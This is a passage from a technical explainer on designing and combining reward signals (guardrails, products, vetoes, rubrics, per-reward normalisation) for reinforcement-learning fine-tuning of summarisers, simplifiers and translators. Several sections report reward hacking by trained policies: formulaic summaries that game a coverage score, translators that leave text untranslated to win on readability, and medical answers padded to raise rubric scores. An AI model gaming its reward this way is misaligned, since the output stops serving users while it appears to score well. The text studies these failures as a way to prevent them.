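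Updating the discriminator during training changes the reward for a given text, so scores from different stages aren't comparable. The discriminator can also learn the wrong distinction. In *Keep it Simple*, the authentic paragraphs are the complex originals, so simple language could become a sign of generated text. *The Summary Loop*, an earlier paper by the same lead author, kept all the scoring models frozen because models trained together might learn to cheat.

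### Guardrails

Some faults are easier to catch with a rule. The two systems use a total of five guardrails, which are pass-or-fail checks that lower or cancel the reward when a known fault appears.

| System | Check | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| *The Summary Loop* | Repetition | a three-word sequence occurs more than once |
| *The Summary Loop* | Unfinished text | the summary hits the length limit without an end marker |
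| *The Summary Loop* | Reused pattern | one word fills the same position in over half of the last 100 summaries |
| *Keep it Simple* | Length | the output is less than 0.6 or more than 1.5 times as long as the source |
| *Keep it Simple* | New names | the output names a person, place or other entity that the source doesn't |

In *The Summary Loop*, a failed check subtracts 2 from the reward, which is most of what a good summary could earn. In *Keep it Simple*, a failed check reduces the whole reward to zero.

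The repetition check directly addresses the weakness of log-probability. Laban and colleagues added the pattern check after one policy began writing every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z". The policy filled the gaps with names and keywords from the article, which raised the coverage score slightly but often made the sentence false. Each summary could pass as fluent by itself, so the check had to compare many outputs. In the finished models, between 2% and 5% of summaries failed each check.

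A good guardrail rarely fails a good text. The length limits in *Keep it Simple* pass 98% of human-written simplifications. The check on names is more likely to fail a good text, as Laban and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a writer who replaces the city La Paz with the country Bolivia. The change is accurate and may help the reader, but it cancels the reward. They accepted this because most of the new names that text generators introduced were wrong. Over many updates, though, the policy also learns to avoid useful substitutions.

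The same check misses any error that uses names from the source, so it can supplement a faithfulness score but not replace it. It would have passed the summary by Böhm and colleagues' system that attributed Pacquiao's promise to Mayweather, because the article named both boxers. It also passes Candidate A.

Guardrails are still used with newer models. *PEGRL* (2026), which trains Qwen3 models to translate, gives a total reward of −1 to any output that repeats itself too much or runs on without end.

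### Whether capable models still need a fluency reward

The policies in both of Laban's systems started from GPT-2, a weak text generator by current standards. A modern policy is fluent before reinforcement learning begins, so a KL penalty, which keeps it close to its starting point, might be enough to keep it fluent.

Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, report such a case from Meta. Their policy summarises an advertisement and the web page it links to, and a second model uses the summaries to classify the advertisement as misleading or not. The reward is 1 if the classification is correct and 0 otherwise. They also defined reward terms for faithfulness and fluency, but set both weights to zero because the simple reward and a KL penalty kept the summaries faithful and fluent enough. They add that the terms may still be useful where a model hallucinates or its output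 degenerates.

This evidence is fairly weak because the published results measure the accuracy of the decisions, not the language of the summaries, and another model reads the summaries. The training was also short, with at most three rounds and one pass over the data per round, so the policy had little time to drift.

Samuel and colleagues studied the question more carefully, in Norwegian. They took an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on a great deal of Norwegian text, and trained it further with a KL penalty and a reward for overall quality that didn't mention fluency. The judge, Mistral Nemo, produced poor Norwegian itself. Five native speakers then compared answers to 100 prompts. They preferred the trained model's fluency to the judge's in 91.8% of comparisons, and to that of a version of the same model trained to copy machine-translated answers in 67.5%.

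Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with eight different judges. On an automatic fluency score, the judges ranged from 39 to 84 out of 100, but every policy ended between 92 and 94. They suggest that the policy stays fluent because it trains only on its own outputs, which are already fluent. The judge had an English reference answer for each prompt, so the reward wasn't reference-free, but the policy can't have learned good Norwegian from an English text.

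Training can worsen a model's style while leaving its grammar intact, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found in *Right in the Right Way*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write short stories, rewarding stories that a language-model judge preferred to human ones. About 30% of the resulting stories were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other training methods, and more than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. A stronger KL penalty kept the style closer to human writing but reduced the gain in quality. Damani and colleagues explain that the penalty works token by token, whereas overwriting is a property of the whole text, so each word of an overwritten story can be quite probable.

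To fix this, they again trained a discriminator alongside the policy. When the discriminator was given full stories, it relied on length, and the policy's outputs swung between long and short. It worked better when given only short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. The policy's outputs then stayed much closer to human stories and won nearly as many comparisons as without the discriminator. The method needs human stories, and this experiment used 25,000. GPT-5.5 assigned the style labels, so the experiment doesn't show how human readers would have judged the change.

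Translation gives another reason to reward naturalness separately. The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" means that the speaker's teacher is nice and is a woman. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits the teacher's gender, while "My female teacher is nice" includes it but sounds odd. Flamich and colleagues prove that, except in rare cases, a system near the best achievable performance can gain accuracy only by giving up some naturalness. The loss may be slight between closely related languages. A reward for accuracy alone would push a strong translator towards "female teacher", and a KL penalty would only slow the drift. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) accordingly includes among its rewards a judge that penalizes phrases a native speaker wouldn't write.

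## Joining sub-rewards by sums, products and vetoes

A developer who scores preference, faithfulness and fluency separately has to combine the scores into one number before training. The combining rule determines how much a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another.

### Four rules for the same two summaries

The council example had two readable summaries. A, "The council did approve the plan", is false, and B, "Councillors rejected the proposal", is true. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1. We assume the preference model was trained on the choices of judges who rarely checked the source, so A has the higher preference score.

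| | Preference | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (false) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B (reworded) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Here are the rewards under four rules. The last rule adds the scores but sets the total to zero if faithfulness is below 0.5.

| Rule | A (false) | B (reworded) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sum, preference counted twice | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Product | 0.162 | 0.252 |
| Sum with a veto on faithfulness | 0 | 2.0 |

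The plain sums tie because A scores 0.7 lower than B on faithfulness but 0.5 higher on preference and 0.2 higher on fluency. In a plain sum, a gain of 0.1 in fluency offsets a loss of 0.1 in faithfulness, however unfaithful the text already is. Weights change the rate at which one score offsets another, but the rate is still fixed. A developer who counts preference twice has decided, perhaps unintentionally, that a gain of 0.1 in preference makes up for a loss of 0.2 in faithfulness.

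If we multiply the scores, doubling one makes up for halving another, but a zero in any of them makes the whole reward zero. B wins under this rule because its faithfulness score is 4.5 times A's, while A's leads in preference and fluency multiply to only 2.9.

A veto removes the whole reward when a sub-reward falls below a threshold, however high the other sub-rewards are, and otherwise has no effect. If the threshold for faithfulness is 0.5, a summary that scores 0.51 keeps its whole reward and one that scores 0.49 gets nothing, so small errors by the checker matter a great deal near the threshold.

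A product doesn't guarantee that the true summary gets the highest reward. Doubling one factor would double every output's reward and leave the ranking unchanged, so a developer has to raise preference to a power to give it more weight. With preference squared, A gets 0.146 and B gets 0.101.

Products also need scores with a meaningful zero, which a preference model's scores lack because they include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. The constant doesn't affect the ranking in a sum, but it can reverse the ranking in a product. If both preference scores above were 0.3 lower, the products would be 0.108 for A and 0.063 for B. A developer who wants to multiply should first convert the preference score into a quantity without that constant, such as the probability of beating one fixed output for the same prompt.

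### Weak factors and zeros

Write the product as $P = p \cdot f \cdot l$, for preference, faithfulness and fluency. The gain from a small improvement in faithfulness is

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial f} = p \cdot l = \frac{P}{f},$$

which is the product divided by the factor that improves. The smaller the factor, the larger the gain. For A, the rate is 0.162/0.2, or 0.81, for faithfulness and only 0.18 for preference or fluency. Among several outputs like A, an extra 0.1 of faithfulness therefore raises the reward 4.5 times as much as an extra 0.1 of preference. Under a plain sum, the two improvements would count the same.

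Multiplying the sub-rewards helps when an output has one weak property. If it has two, each low score reduces the gain from improving the other. For an output with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, doubling one of the weak scores raises the reward by only 0.009.

GRPO can rescale small differences in reward within a group, but if every output scores zero, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, even if some outputs were much better than others in ways the veto hid. If each output independently has a 10% chance of passing a veto, a group of eight has a 43% chance of containing no passes. Strict vetoes are therefore most wasteful early in training, when the policy fails them most often.

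Subtracting a fixed penalty avoids the problem. If all eight outputs fail the same check and lose 2 points each, the mean also drops by 2, so the advantages still reflect the other sub-rewards.

### Choosing the weights of a sum

*The Summary Loop* uses a weighted sum with penalties. Laban and colleagues multiply coverage by 5, add fluency with a weight of 1, and subtract 2 for a failed guardrail. Their 45-word summaries averaged 0.404 on coverage and 0.627 on fluency, so coverage supplied about 2.0 points of the reward and fluency 0.6. At these weights, raising fluency from 0 to 1 adds as much reward as restoring another fifth of the blanked-out words. A policy could therefore write some bad grammar and still raise its reward through coverage. A failed guardrail is much harder to offset, because it takes an extra 0.4 of coverage, about as much as an entire human-written summary provides.

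Finding good weights can take many training runs. Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, trained a model to select words and phrases from an article. Their reward adds four parts: how well the selection helps a second model answer questions, how many words it shares with a human-written abstract, how rarely it switches between selecting and skipping, and how close it comes to a target length. The questions and the word overlap both depend on the abstract, so the reward is partly reference-based. With one weight fixed at 1, trying ten values for each of the other three would take 1,000 combinations. Arumae and Liu set one weight to twice another, which would cut that to 100, and tuned the remaining two on held-out articles.

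Pasunuru and Bansal tried to avoid choosing weights for their summariser's two rewards, one for salient words and one for entailment, by training on them in alternate batches of articles. But two small updates, one on each reward, have nearly the same effect as one update on their sum, so alternating amounts to weighting them equally. If one reward varies ten times as much as the other, it still moves the policy roughly ten times as far. They also still had to tune the balance between reinforcement learning and supervised training.

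The combination did slightly better than its parts. Salience alone gave a ROUGE-L of 37.00, and salience with entailment gave 37.10. On 100 articles, raters found the combination's summaries more relevant than those of an earlier supervised system in 55 cases and less relevant in 34. Neither result is from a comparison of alternation with a weighted sum. The rewards also relied on references. The entailment classifier used the human summary as its premise because it did worse with the whole article.

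### Weights from the spread of ratings

A developer can also derive the weights from the ratings themselves. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rate responses on ten safety rules, such as whether a response avoids stereotypes. For each rule $k$ they computed the entropy of its ratings,

$$H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z) \log p_k(z),$$

where $p_k(z)$ is the share of responses that received rating $z$. Entropy is zero if a rule gives every response the same rating, and highest if it uses all the ratings equally often. Li and colleagues then checked how often each rule gave the higher rating to the response that people preferred. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate, with correlations of −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. They therefore set the weights to

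$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

with $\tau = 2$. The effect is fairly gentle. A rule with an entropy of 1 gets about 1.6 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2.

On the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, this weighting reached 88.5% accuracy. Equal weights gave 85.5%, random weights 84.2%, and a small network trained to choose the weights 86.0%. Nearly all the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 83.1%.

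The reasoning behind the method is weaker than the results. A rule that gives every response full marks has zero entropy and so gets the largest possible weight, though it can't tell any two responses apart. Li and colleagues prove that training would give almost no weight to a "maximally entropic" rule, but the proof defines such a rule as one that doesn't rate correct responses higher, and high entropy doesn't imply that kind of inaccuracy. The link between entropy and accuracy is an observation about ten safety rules, so a developer should check that it holds for other criteria before relying on it. For example, a faithfulness checker that passes nearly everything would have low entropy and so get a large weight. Li and colleagues also tested the weights only on finished pairs of responses, without training a policy on the combined reward.

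### Keep it Simple, a product of four parts

*Keep it Simple*, which rewrites news paragraphs in simpler language, is the fullest example of a multiplied reward. Laban and colleagues multiply simplicity, fluency, salience and the guardrails, each between 0 and 1. They chose a product because a very low score on one component sharply reduces it. For example, an exact copy of the source is perfectly fluent and keeps all the content, so it would do well under a sum, but its simplicity score of zero makes the product zero.

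Simplicity is itself a product of two scores. One uses the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, a readability formula based on the lengths of sentences and words. The target depends on the source: a paragraph at grade 10 should drop by 3.1 grades, and one at grade 6 by 1.1. The other score compares how common the inserted and deleted words are, on a scale from 0 to 8. The target is an average rise of 0.4, and overshooting lowers the score as much as falling short. If a paragraph's only change were replacing "vigorous" (3.54) with "strong" (5.23), the rise of 1.69 would give a word score of zero, and therefore a total reward of zero.

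Salience uses the fill-in-the-blank test from *The Summary Loop*, but with about 40% of the words blanked out, since a simplification should keep nearly everything. Fluency contributes two factors to the product: the language-model score and the score from the discriminator described earlier.

The policy, a GPT-2 model, wrote eight versions of each paragraph, and the trainer subtracted their mean reward from each version's reward, as GRPO later did. An older method compared only two versions, and in about 30% of cases their rewards were so close that the example was wasted. The model was trained on 7 million news articles without simplified versions. Human simplifications from Newsela, a company whose editors rewrite news for schools, were used only to set targets and limits.

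To test whether each part was necessary, Laban and colleagues trained three more models, each without one component, and showed what they wrote about NASA's Curiosity rover reaching 3,000 days on Mars:

- **All components:** "NASA's Curiosity rover has now passed 3,000 days of travel", followed by a plain sentence about the new panorama.
- **No fluency:** broken fragments such as "The of.. To mark. The space agency has."
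- **No salience:** readable sentences that leave out the 3,000 days and never name Mars.
- **No simplicity:** a fluent rewrite in which the agency "has unveiled a stunning new panoramic view", harder to read than the original according to readability formulas.

### How well the product worked

Laban and colleagues compared the system with others on 500 paragraphs that have human simplifications. They used SARI, a reference-based simplification metric that measures how well a system adds, deletes and keeps the right words, and Lexile, a readability measure that was not part of the reward.

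| System | SARI | BLEU | Easier by Lexile | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained on human simplifications | 0.470 | 0.719 | 52% | 0.894 |
| ACCESS (supervised) | 0.666 | 0.649 | 63% | 0.805 |
| ACCESS, shorter outputs | 0.674 | 0.644 | 64% | 0.789 |
| Unsup NTS (unsupervised) | 0.677 | 0.535 | 57% | 0.618 |
| Multiplied reward | 0.709 | 0.526 | 72% | 0.640 |

The multiplied reward gave the best SARI, 0.032 ahead of the next system, and the lowest BLEU. The two metrics rank these systems in nearly opposite order because a model that changes little of the input scores high on BLEU but low on SARI, which measures simplification.

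The three reduced models show how little either metric proves.

| Model | SARI | BLEU | Easier by Lexile | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All components | 0.709 | 0.526 | 72% | 0.64 |
| No fluency | 0.718 | 0.611 | 95% | 0.90 |
| No salience | 0.695 | 0.591 | 65% | 0.70 |
| No simplicity | 0.672 | 0.617 | 23% | 0.81 |

The model that wrote broken fragments beat the full model on all four measures. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of the metrics, since a model can do well on them by stringing together high-scoring phrases. The evidence for the fluency component therefore comes from reading the outputs. Even coverage was higher without the salience component, perhaps because that model's outputs were as long as the originals, while the full model's were 15% shorter.

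The better evidence comes from a reading test. Crowd workers read one of five versions of a short news text, answered five multiple-choice questions, and resubmitted their answers until all were right.

| Version | Seconds | Length relative to original | Speed-up adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 174.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human simplification | 163.3 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| ACCESS | 188.5 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
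| GPT-2 trained on human simplifications | 161.0 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Multiplied reward | 142.6 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

Readers finished the system's text 18% faster than the original, a statistically significant difference. But the text was also 13% shorter. After adjusting for length, the speed-up was only 6%, compared with 15% for human simplifications. The result varied widely between the four articles. The average time fell from 208 to 119 seconds on an article about an iceberg, but rose from 167 to 171 on one about library camps. Each of these averages comes from about a dozen readers.

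The system's version of the camps article also contains an error that the reward couldn't catch. In the original, 54 camps "were held virtually", but the system wrote that they "were held mostly". Multiplying sub-rewards protects only the properties included as factors, and this product has no factor for faithfulness. The guardrail didn't detect the error either, because the sentence introduces no new name.

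### A veto that removes praise

A veto doesn't have to cancel the whole reward. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, built detectors for two faults that image generators develop when they train on human preference: garbled lettering, and photographic realism where the user asked for another style. After putting the scores on a common scale with a mean of zero, they applied

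$$\bar z = z - v \cdot \max(z, 0),$$

where $z$ is the preference score and $v$ is 1 if a detector finds a fault. An above-average preference score drops to zero, and a below-average one stays as it is. Simply setting the score to zero would have been a mistake, because an image at −0.8 would then gain from having the fault. Avoiding the fault earns nothing, so the policy can't collect reward just by satisfying the detectors.

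Ban and colleagues compared this veto with adding the detectors' verdicts to the sum as one more score. A model judge preferred the trained model to the untrained one 63.5% of the time with the veto and 52.6% with the added score. For a second preference model, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%. Training without any detectors did as well as the veto on overall preference, at 64.2% and 58.1%. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using a fault detector as a veto rather than as an added score, but much weaker evidence that using one raises overall quality. It also used images, with a single training run per setting, though the formula isn't specific to images.

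### Rubric rewards

Fixed components like simplicity or fluency apply to every input. The current approach is to write separate criteria for each prompt, called a rubric. A language-model judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted average:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

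where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise.

One of Gunjal and colleagues' prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones are using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Three are important, such as explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. One is optional, and one covers a pitfall. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. A response that meets every criterion except the dose would still earn 4.3 out of 5.3, or 81% of the reward.

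Some rubrics give faults a negative weight. The program that totals the score can subtract points when a fault appears or, as in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), add points when the response avoids it. For a given prompt, the two versions differ only by a constant and a scale, and GRPO removes both, so the choice matters only if the program also sets negative totals to zero.

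Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the weighted average in medicine and science. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with several rewards and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. For every rubric in this table, the judge gave a single rating.

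| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

HealthBench scores responses with rubrics, so it favours models trained on rubrics. Rubrics also work better when they are written with a reference, so the best automatic version isn't fully reference-free. The judge never sees the reference, but the criteria contain much of its content.

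The weights made little difference. Removing the importance labels gave 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. One possible reason is that the effective weights may differ from the stated ones. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can separate good from bad responses by different amounts on different criteria. If its scores are 0.9 and 0.1 on one criterion but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, the first criterion has four times the influence when the weights are equal.

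### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

The bicarbonate example suggests a way to exploit a weighted average, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found policies that did this. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical rubrics. They measured the rubric score, which resembles the training reward, and appropriateness, scored on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were kept out of training. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

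Before training, the researchers edited 300 of the model's answers to see what the reward encouraged. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy therefore gains reward by adding such mentions, even when they displace the key recommendation.

They then kept the criteria word for word and changed only the rule for combining them. In one version, related criteria formed a group that counted only if the response met all of them. In another, the judge gave the whole list one score. Their method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a single description and adds a clause naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

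| Reward | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Grouping works like the product above. If the criteria in a group are independent, the expected gain from improving the chance of meeting one of them is scaled by the group's weight and by the chances of meeting all the others. For four other criteria, those chances multiply to 0.66 if each is 0.9 but only 0.008 if each is 0.3, so improving on one easy criterion adds almost nothing when the others are unlikely to be met. The drawback is that zeros can produce ties. With all criteria in a single group, about two thirds of the sampled groups of answers received identical rewards and so gave no signal.

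Other remedies failed, with appropriateness at 27.1 after halving the length limit and 25.3 after changing the weights. Appropriateness improved when criteria were no longer scored separately and added up. But the table doesn't show that strict all-or-nothing groups are the best choice, since a version of ProRubric with partial credit reached 36.3. Every reward in the table still left the model's appropriateness well below its starting level, because material in one group can make up for failures in another. Supervised training on example answers ended at 66.3.

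In writing, by contrast, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points under the plain weighted sum, and two judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model. The researchers don't know why, though they suggest that these policies may work extra material into the text instead of appending it. A sum is a poor fit for medicine, where one missed decision can ruin an answer. Faithfulness in a summary seems closer to medicine, because a single reversed fact can make the rest worthless.

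### Adding criteria one at a time

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, change the weights during training. They found that when a model trains on one criterion for stories, such as a coherent plot, its score on that criterion keeps improving, but the stories' overall quality peaks after about 100 steps and then declines. So they begin with one criterion and add another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the older ones share the rest. With five criteria, the newest has a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.125 each.

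The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model. It compares every pair of stories in a group on each criterion, and a story's score is the share of comparisons it wins. A group of eight needs 28 comparisons per criterion, or 364 with 13 criteria, so the method takes a lot of compute.

On short fiction, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way beat its untrained version in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric with absolute scores. Three professional annotators also preferred its stories to the untrained model's in 70.5% of cases, but they did not compare it with the fixed-rubric model.

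Much of the improvement came from comparing stories instead of rating them. Comparisons with a fixed rubric reached 69.6%, while adding criteria gradually but rating each story separately reached 55.7%. Weighting all the criteria introduced so far equally gave 72.1%, so the extra emphasis on the newest one added little. On HealthBench, by contrast, comparisons added little. Gradual criteria with absolute ratings improved the score by 13.4%, close to the full method's 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues attribute this difference to the criteria: a judge can check fairly reliably whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, but it is easier to decide whether a story has a clear plot by comparing it with another story.

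## Scale and correlation between sub-rewards during training

As with the rubric criteria, a sub-reward's influence on training depends on how far apart its scores are within a group of outputs, as well as on the weight the developer gives it. If two sub-rewards have equal weights, the one whose scores are further apart has more influence. A sub-reward that every output fully satisfies has no influence.

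### Spread and influence

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, work out the size of the effect. If the sub-rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a sub-reward $r_i$ and GRPO's advantage $A$ is

$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that sub-reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the sum. Suppose one sub-reward has a standard deviation of 5 and the other of 1. The sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25 + 1}$, or 5.1, so the correlations are 0.98 and 0.20. Multiplying the second sub-reward by 5 would even them out, but only for as long as the two spreads stay the same, and they change as the policy learns.

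Ichihara and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of BLEURT, which compares the translation with a reference, and a Japanese readability score. The model learned to leave the text in English. One such output scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, a total of 1.56, while a clumsy but real translation scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09. The untranslated output lost much less on BLEURT than it gained on readability.

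*MO-GRPO* addresses this by normalising each reward within the group to a standard deviation of 1 before adding them. The table shows the results for the same model on English-to-Chinese translation, where GPT-4o-mini compared its translations with the untrained model's. In the last two columns, the readability score includes a large penalty for any output that a language detector doesn't recognise as Chinese.

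| Training | Not in Chinese | Preferred to untrained | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Preferred, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | – | 14.7% | – |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| Each reward normalised | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Leaving out GRPO's division doesn't help, because it rescales the whole sum without changing the balance between the sub-rewards. The guardrail penalty closes most of the gap, but the developer has to discover the fault first. Normalising the sub-rewards separately prevented the fault without anyone having to anticipate it. No human readers judged the translations.

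When two rewards conflict, giving them equal influence can mean that training achieves very little. Ichihara and colleagues paired a preference model that favours long answers with a reward for matching the reference's length, and normalising the two separately left both of a Qwen model's scores almost unchanged. They consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards.

### What a sum loses

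Adding sub-rewards before normalising them has another problem besides scale. Suppose the policy writes two summaries, and each can pass or fail a faithfulness check and a fluency check. The table compares adding the two results and then normalising the sum, as GRPO does, with normalising each result before adding them.

| What the two summaries pass | Totals | Advantages, sum first | Advantages, each normalised first |
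|---|---|---|---|
| Neither check; one check | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| Neither check; both checks | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| Faithfulness only; fluency only | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

When GRPO compares two summaries and one fails both the faithfulness and fluency checks, the other gets the same credit whether it passes one check or both. Normalising each check's score before adding them doubles the credit for passing both. If one summary is only faithful and the other only fluent, both methods give them equal credit, so the developer still has to decide which matters more.

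Liu and colleagues built their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), on this observation in January 2026. It normalises each sub-reward $r_k$ within the group and adds the results with weights $w_k$:

$$A = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

So far, this is *MO-GRPO* with weights. GDPO then normalises the advantages again across the whole batch of prompts. This keeps them from growing as the developer adds sub-rewards, while preserving the difference between ±1 and ±2. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

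Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. In tool calling, they rewarded the correct call and the correct format. In mathematics, they rewarded the correct answer and staying under 4,000 tokens. In programming, they gave one reward for passing tests and another for a correct program within the length limit. Some runs added a third for code that ran without errors.

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
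|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME mathematics, Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| CodeContests programming, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Tests passed, two rewards | 63.2% | 65.8% |

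Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, models trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often than those trained with GRPO in all 15 comparisons and were more accurate in 10. On programming tasks with three rewards, the GDPO models passed about as many tests as the GRPO models but produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers. On AIME, all three models were more accurate before training, when most of their answers exceeded the limit. Both methods shortened the answers, but GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO.

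These are all exact checks by a program, not learned scores of prose.

### Small differences at full weight

GRPO magnifies small differences in the total score, and GDPO magnifies them in every sub-reward. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect divides each sub-reward's weight by its standard deviation on that prompt, so a fluency score that barely varies gets a large weight.

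Suppose a policy that already writes well produces three summaries with these invented scores:

| Summary | Faithfulness | Fluency | Advantage, sum first | Advantage, each normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 | +0.70 | −0.52 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | +0.72 | +0.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.99 | −1.41 | −0.19 |

GRPO's plain sum of the rewards clearly favours the two faithful summaries. Normalising each reward separately makes a 0.02 difference in fluency outweigh a factual error, and training lowers the probability of summary 1 more than that of the false summary 3.

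A developer can avoid both problems by dividing each sub-reward by a fixed number, such as its typical standard deviation over many groups. Ichihara and colleagues tried this with means and standard deviations from an older set of translations. The policy didn't sacrifice accuracy for readability, and the results were only slightly worse than with separate normalisation. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. The scale has to suit the data, though, and they found it differed between kinds of text. A fixed scale seems safer for a policy whose outputs are nearly all fluent.

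### Easy and nearly satisfied sub-rewards

Sub-rewards also differ in how easy they are to earn. In the mathematics experiments, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, and accuracy fell at first as the answers got shorter. Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by lowering the weight on length from 1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

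Making the easy reward depend on the hard one worked better. When a 7-billion-parameter model earned the length reward only for correct answers, its AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. This rule vetoes one sub-reward instead of the whole sum. A summariser could likewise earn credit for fluency only if the summary is faithful, though these experiments didn't test that.

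An easy sub-reward can keep its influence even when the policy has almost mastered it. If seven of eight outputs pass a check, normalising gives each of them +0.38 and the failure −2.65. If half had failed, each failure would have received only −1. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, therefore reduce the weight of a sub-reward as its average approaches the maximum:

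$$\tilde{w}_k = w_k (1 - s_k)^\gamma$$

Here $s_k$ is the batch's average score on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly a high average reduces a sub-reward's weight. With $\gamma = 0.75$, a sub-reward averaging 0.95 gets about a sixth of the weight of one averaging 0.40.

In mathematics, this rule was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons but broke the length limit more often in 10. Each setting had one training run. In a separate test with repeated runs, the rule averaged 49.9% on four benchmarks, compared with 42.6% for GDPO and 47.4% for SAW, a method that sets weights by how much each reward varies. The rule also improved the share of tests passed on three of four programming benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on prose.

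The rule would be hard to apply to a preference model, whose scores have no fixed maximum. It also treats any gap below the maximum score as room for improvement, which may be wrong if the remaining failures are the checker's mistakes. A sub-reward with a high average can still be important. If 95% of summaries are faithful, the developer may care most about the other 5%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee that the policy will keep what it has learned.

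### When two sub-rewards overlap

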